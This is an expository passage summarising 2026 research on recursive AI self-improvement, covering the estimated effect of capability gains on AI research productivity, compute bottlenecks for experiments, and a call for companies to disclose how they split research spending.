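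Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strongly better AI models currently speed up the research that produces them. In their model, progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure is rising. A shortage of computing power for experiments could push it back down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not model this possibility and counts only the computing power that runs the automated researchers.

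Better judgement about which experiments to run could ease the shortage of compute. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes skill at choosing experiments from skill at carrying them out. The nine-optimizer task in ComputeWise is a small example of how much GPU time good choices can save, but even the careful schedule still had to run some experiments.

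Companies could provide much better evidence than this small example. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models.
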